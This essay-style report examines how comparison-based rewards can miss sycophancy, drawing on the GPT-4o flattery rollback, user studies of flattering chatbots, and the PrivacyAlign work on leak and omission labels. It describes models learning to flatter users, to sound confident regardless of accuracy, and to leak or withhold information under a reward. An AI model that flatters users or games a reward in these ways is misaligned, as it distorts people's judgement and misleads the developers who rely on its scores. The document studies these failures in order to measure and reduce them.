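Training on more prompts also averages out random errors but strengthens systematic ones. Suppose a confident tone raises a candidate's reward by 0.01 on average, while chance moves each reward by about 0.5. Over 100 independent comparisons, the average reward has a standard error of 0.05, five times the effect of tone. Over 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.005, half the effect of tone. The longer the training runs, the more reliably the model will learn to sound confident, whether or not its answers improve.

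## Deployed systems: what comparisons missed and what absolute measures add

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

According to the longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, such as better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press to rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

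Changes that are harmless individually can add up, so testing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply earns 0.09 points less than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.04 to the flattering reply's reward. After any one change, the frank reply still leads by 0.05. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.03, and reinforcement learning begins to favour it.

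Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. The measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

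The rollout finished on 25 April. Over the weekend OpenAI saw that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over a behaviour problem even when the A/B results look good.

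This is one case, described by the company at fault. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Several changes happened at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

The case is also weaker evidence against comparisons than it may appear, because a thumbs-up is a pointwise score. OpenAI does not say what its primary reward signal was. If it came from a reward model trained on comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF, comparisons had been restraining the flattery. The safer conclusion is that users can approve of a new version, through ratings or side-by-side choices, while a harmful behaviour gets worse.

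### What flattery does to users

Controlled experiments can measure approval and harm separately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute posted to a Reddit forum, where readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a frank chatbot. The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' answers compared with the frank one.

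| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Making the replies warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change the effects on judgement, nor did telling participants that a human had written them.

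These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised. Whether the users were worse off also depends on who was actually at fault. The first two experiments rely on the forum's verdict, and in the third the chatbot had only one side's account of the conflict.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as allocating a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank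 by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on tasks with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom expected the gap to widen.

The size of the harm, like a win rate, depends on the baseline, and the two studies use different ones. Cheng and colleagues compare a flattering adviser with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison is with no adviser. Flattering advice can be better than none but still worse than frank advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest this, because a version they prompted to be more sycophantic did less to close the gap.

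The studies seem to conflict on what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different sets of instructions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Without this pressure, the versions were about equally accurate on a test of general knowledge.

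Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version and rated their satisfaction out of 5. The accurate version scored 3.76 and the ordinary version 4.41. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. All three studies therefore fit a pattern in which approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's ordinary models, then levels off or falls. If that pattern holds, a trainer who compares candidates with a blunt reference would reward some flattery, while one who uses a gushing reference might penalise it.

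That pattern is a conjecture based on three different tasks. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate settings, and their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. Participants may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement, in which case a more polite tone could close much of the gap.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

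Users often fail to notice sycophancy when they are asked whether a chatbot is helpful. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and their ratings of helpfulness and reliability hardly reflected the difference. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted his mistaken theory. Another, who felt he had done worse with the more sycophantic one, blamed his own questions.

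A direct question works better. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When participants used the scale to rate chatbots in one experiment, those designed to be highly sycophantic scored about 2.3 standard deviations higher than those designed to be less so. The two studies used different people and chatbots, so the wording of the question may not explain the contrast. Still, a developer running an A/B test could easily add such a question.

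A comparison can also measure sycophancy if the developer changes the input instead of the model. In one published test that Naveed and Fain ran, the model gives feedback on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics twice, once after the user has said "I really like" it and once without the remark. A judge decides which feedback is more positive. Excluding ties, a model that ignored the remark would be more positive with it in about half of the comparisons. The ordinary version was more positive with the remark in 94.7% of them, and the version told to put accuracy first in 65.2%. Because 50% represents no effect, each result can be interpreted without comparing it to another model's.

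### Votes, labels and rubrics

Comparing two responses to the same input doesn't establish whether either is acceptable. The simplest remedy is an extra voting option, such as Chatbot Arena's "both are bad", which voters can choose instead of a winner or a tie.

Suppose 100 people compare two chemistry lessons. Thirty prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 50 say that both are bad. Another 100 people compare two fractions lessons and vote the same way, except that the last 50 say the lessons are equally good. If every vote without a winner counts as half a win for each side, A's win rate is 55% in both cases. Only a separate count of the "both are bad" votes shows that the chemistry lessons need work. People who think both lessons are bad but A is slightly better must choose between voting for A and voting "both are bad", so their vote records only one of those opinions.

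A label on each response avoids this problem. The judge states a preference and also marks each response as safe or unsafe, or as accurate or inaccurate. With a rubric, the judge assesses each response separately on several criteria. For the periodic-table lesson, the criteria might be whether the facts were right, whether the teacher answered the student's questions, and whether the student could apply the idea to an unfamiliar element.

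A trainer can combine labels with comparisons by multiplying each response's win rate by 1 if it passes its label and 0 if it fails. A flattering lesson that wins 80% of its comparisons but fails then gets a reward of 0, while a frank one that wins 60% and passes gets 0.6. If every candidate fails, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. Subtracting a fixed penalty from every reward wouldn't change that. The labels still identify prompts where the trainer needs something else, such as a good answer to imitate.

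### PrivacyAlign: labels and preferences together

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected labels and preferences on the same responses. They studied agents that read a user's files and messages and then write on the user's behalf. In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email listing the households that need extra food rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One response includes only that information, while the other adds medical notes about malnourished children, which the logistics officer receiving the email does not need.

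The dataset has 1,350 such pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required. They also chose the better response and explained why. Two annotators agreed on leaks 78.4% of the time, on preferences 78.1% and on omissions 75.8%, so all three judgements appeared about equally repeatable.

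The figure for omissions is misleading, because annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything. Two people who applied that label at random, at the same rate, would agree 72.4% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value is 0.12 for omissions, 0.56 for leaks and 0.61 for preferences. The omission labels were not fully absolute. Annotators did not see the files that the agent had read, so they mostly noticed omissions in one response when the other included the missing information. A label collected side by side can depend on the reference almost as much as a preference does. Showing annotators each response alone, with the source material, would avoid this but take them much longer.

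Tamber and colleagues turned the annotations into two kinds of reward:

- *A trained reward model.* It learned from the preferences and the leak labels, and then judged new responses without seeing any annotations. The researchers left out the omission labels because there were too few positive ones.
- *A judge with annotations.* An untrained model saw two reference responses to the same prompt with everything that people had written about them, including the omission labels, and then compared new responses.

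They also tested an earlier method that rewards a response for containing certain strings of text and penalises it for containing others. The table gives results in per cent. A response is clean if it neither leaks nor omits anything.

| Reward | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B: leaks | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B: omits | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B: clean | Qwen3-4B: clean | Qwen3-8B: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 13.3 |
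| Matching strings | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Trained reward model | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 18.4 |
| Judge with annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.3 | 28.1 |

With the trained reward model, all three models leaked less but omitted more. With the annotated judge, Nemotron reduced its leaks almost as far without omitting more. This suggests that rewarding a model only for avoiding leaks teaches it to withhold information, and that the omission labels limited this effect. But the annotated judge was also given people's written reasons and guidance specific to each prompt, so the difference can't be attributed to the omission labels alone. When the same untrained model judged without any annotations, it made the agents worse. Training one reward model on preferences alone, a second with leak labels added and a third with omission labels as well would show what each contributes.

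Both rewards compare each of four responses only with the other three, on a scale from −2 to +2, and average the margins. The margins cancel out across the four responses, so apart from penalties for format and length, four emails that all leak earn the same average reward as four careful ones. The labels help decide which response wins. Outside the reward, the researchers use an absolute measure: they measure clean rates and use them to choose the final checkpoint.

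The clean rates also show how little a win rate can reveal. Suppose a judge always prefers a clean response to one that isn't clean and splits all other pairs evenly. Then

win rate of the new model over the old = 1/2 + (new clean rate − old clean rate) / 2

Nemotron's improvement from 19.1% to 32.6% would give it a win rate of about 57% over its earlier version. A model that improved from 80% to 93.5% would have the same win rate, though it would fail on fewer than one in 15 tasks while Nemotron still fails on two-thirds.

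An update can even win most comparisons while making an unwanted behaviour more common. Suppose it raises the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 15%, and judges reject all of these replies. If they prefer the new model's other replies 65% of the time, the new model still wins about 55% of comparisons. A developer who reported only the win rate would present the update as an improvement, although the rate of sycophantic replies had tripled.

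References can also improve absolute judgements when they serve as worked examples rather than as responses to compare against. When four large models labelled new responses as leaking or not, their average κ with one another rose from 0.47 to 0.71 once they could see the two reference responses with the human annotations. Agreement alone could reflect a shared error, so the researchers also labelled 30 test items themselves. A judge that saw annotations only on the other response in each pair matched the researchers' leak labels with a κ of 0.54, up from 0.45 without annotations. The annotators' majority labels reached 0.62.

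### Outcomes after the interaction

All these measures depend on someone's reading of the text. A trainer can instead look at what happens afterwards, such as whether the student passes a test a week later. Conlon and Schwardmann did a version of this by scoring decisions that had a right answer. In a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the chatbots. A language model graded each draft separately against an English exam rubric, without information about which chatbot version gave the feedback or whether the draft came before or after it. The drafts improved by 0.3 points out of 5 on average, and the final scores did not differ detectably between the versions.

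Some later outcomes do not measure benefit. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering model, so rewarding return visits would encourage flattery. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction carries a similar risk, although people may revise their opinion of bad advice after experiencing the results.

Useful outcomes are also slow to arrive and noisy. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 1,090 independent observations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the accuracy gain in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. A developer can collect that many observations to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to decide which of eight replies to one question deserves a reward.

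### Where no absolute scale exists

Jia and colleagues, who trained a model on creative writing, doubt that every task has an absolute scale. They cite a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in the literary arts, and place tasks on a spectrum from mathematics to fiction and open-ended conversation. A reader might rate a story 7 this week and 6 next week, but still make the same choice between that story and another.

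This is a reasonable objection to scoring overall quality, and pointwise scores of writing have caused serious errors, such as rewarding self-praise, which Jia and colleagues found. They still used pointwise scores to select training data for their comparative judge. Starting with about 30,000 pairs of texts, they scored every text with a pointwise reward model and kept about 10,000 pairs in which the winner scored highly and led by a wide margin.

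Narrow absolute measures can be wrong too. Tamber and colleagues examined the 729 training examples behind the string-matching method and found 37 in which the lists of rewarded and penalised text conflicted. One example, about a hotel booking, both rewarded and penalised the phrase "250 attendees". In an older privacy benchmark, a user asks an agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs, but the labels treat those details as sensitive, so the agent can score well on that task only by ignoring the request.

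These errors are easier to find and correct than a gradual shift in what raters think deserves a 7, because anyone can read the request and see that the label is wrong. The objection to absolute scales is also weaker when the question is specific. Readers can usually agree on whether a chatbot abandoned a correct answer because the user objected, even though they may never agree on how good a story is. A developer can therefore rank stories by comparison and still limit how often the model may abandon correct answers when users object.
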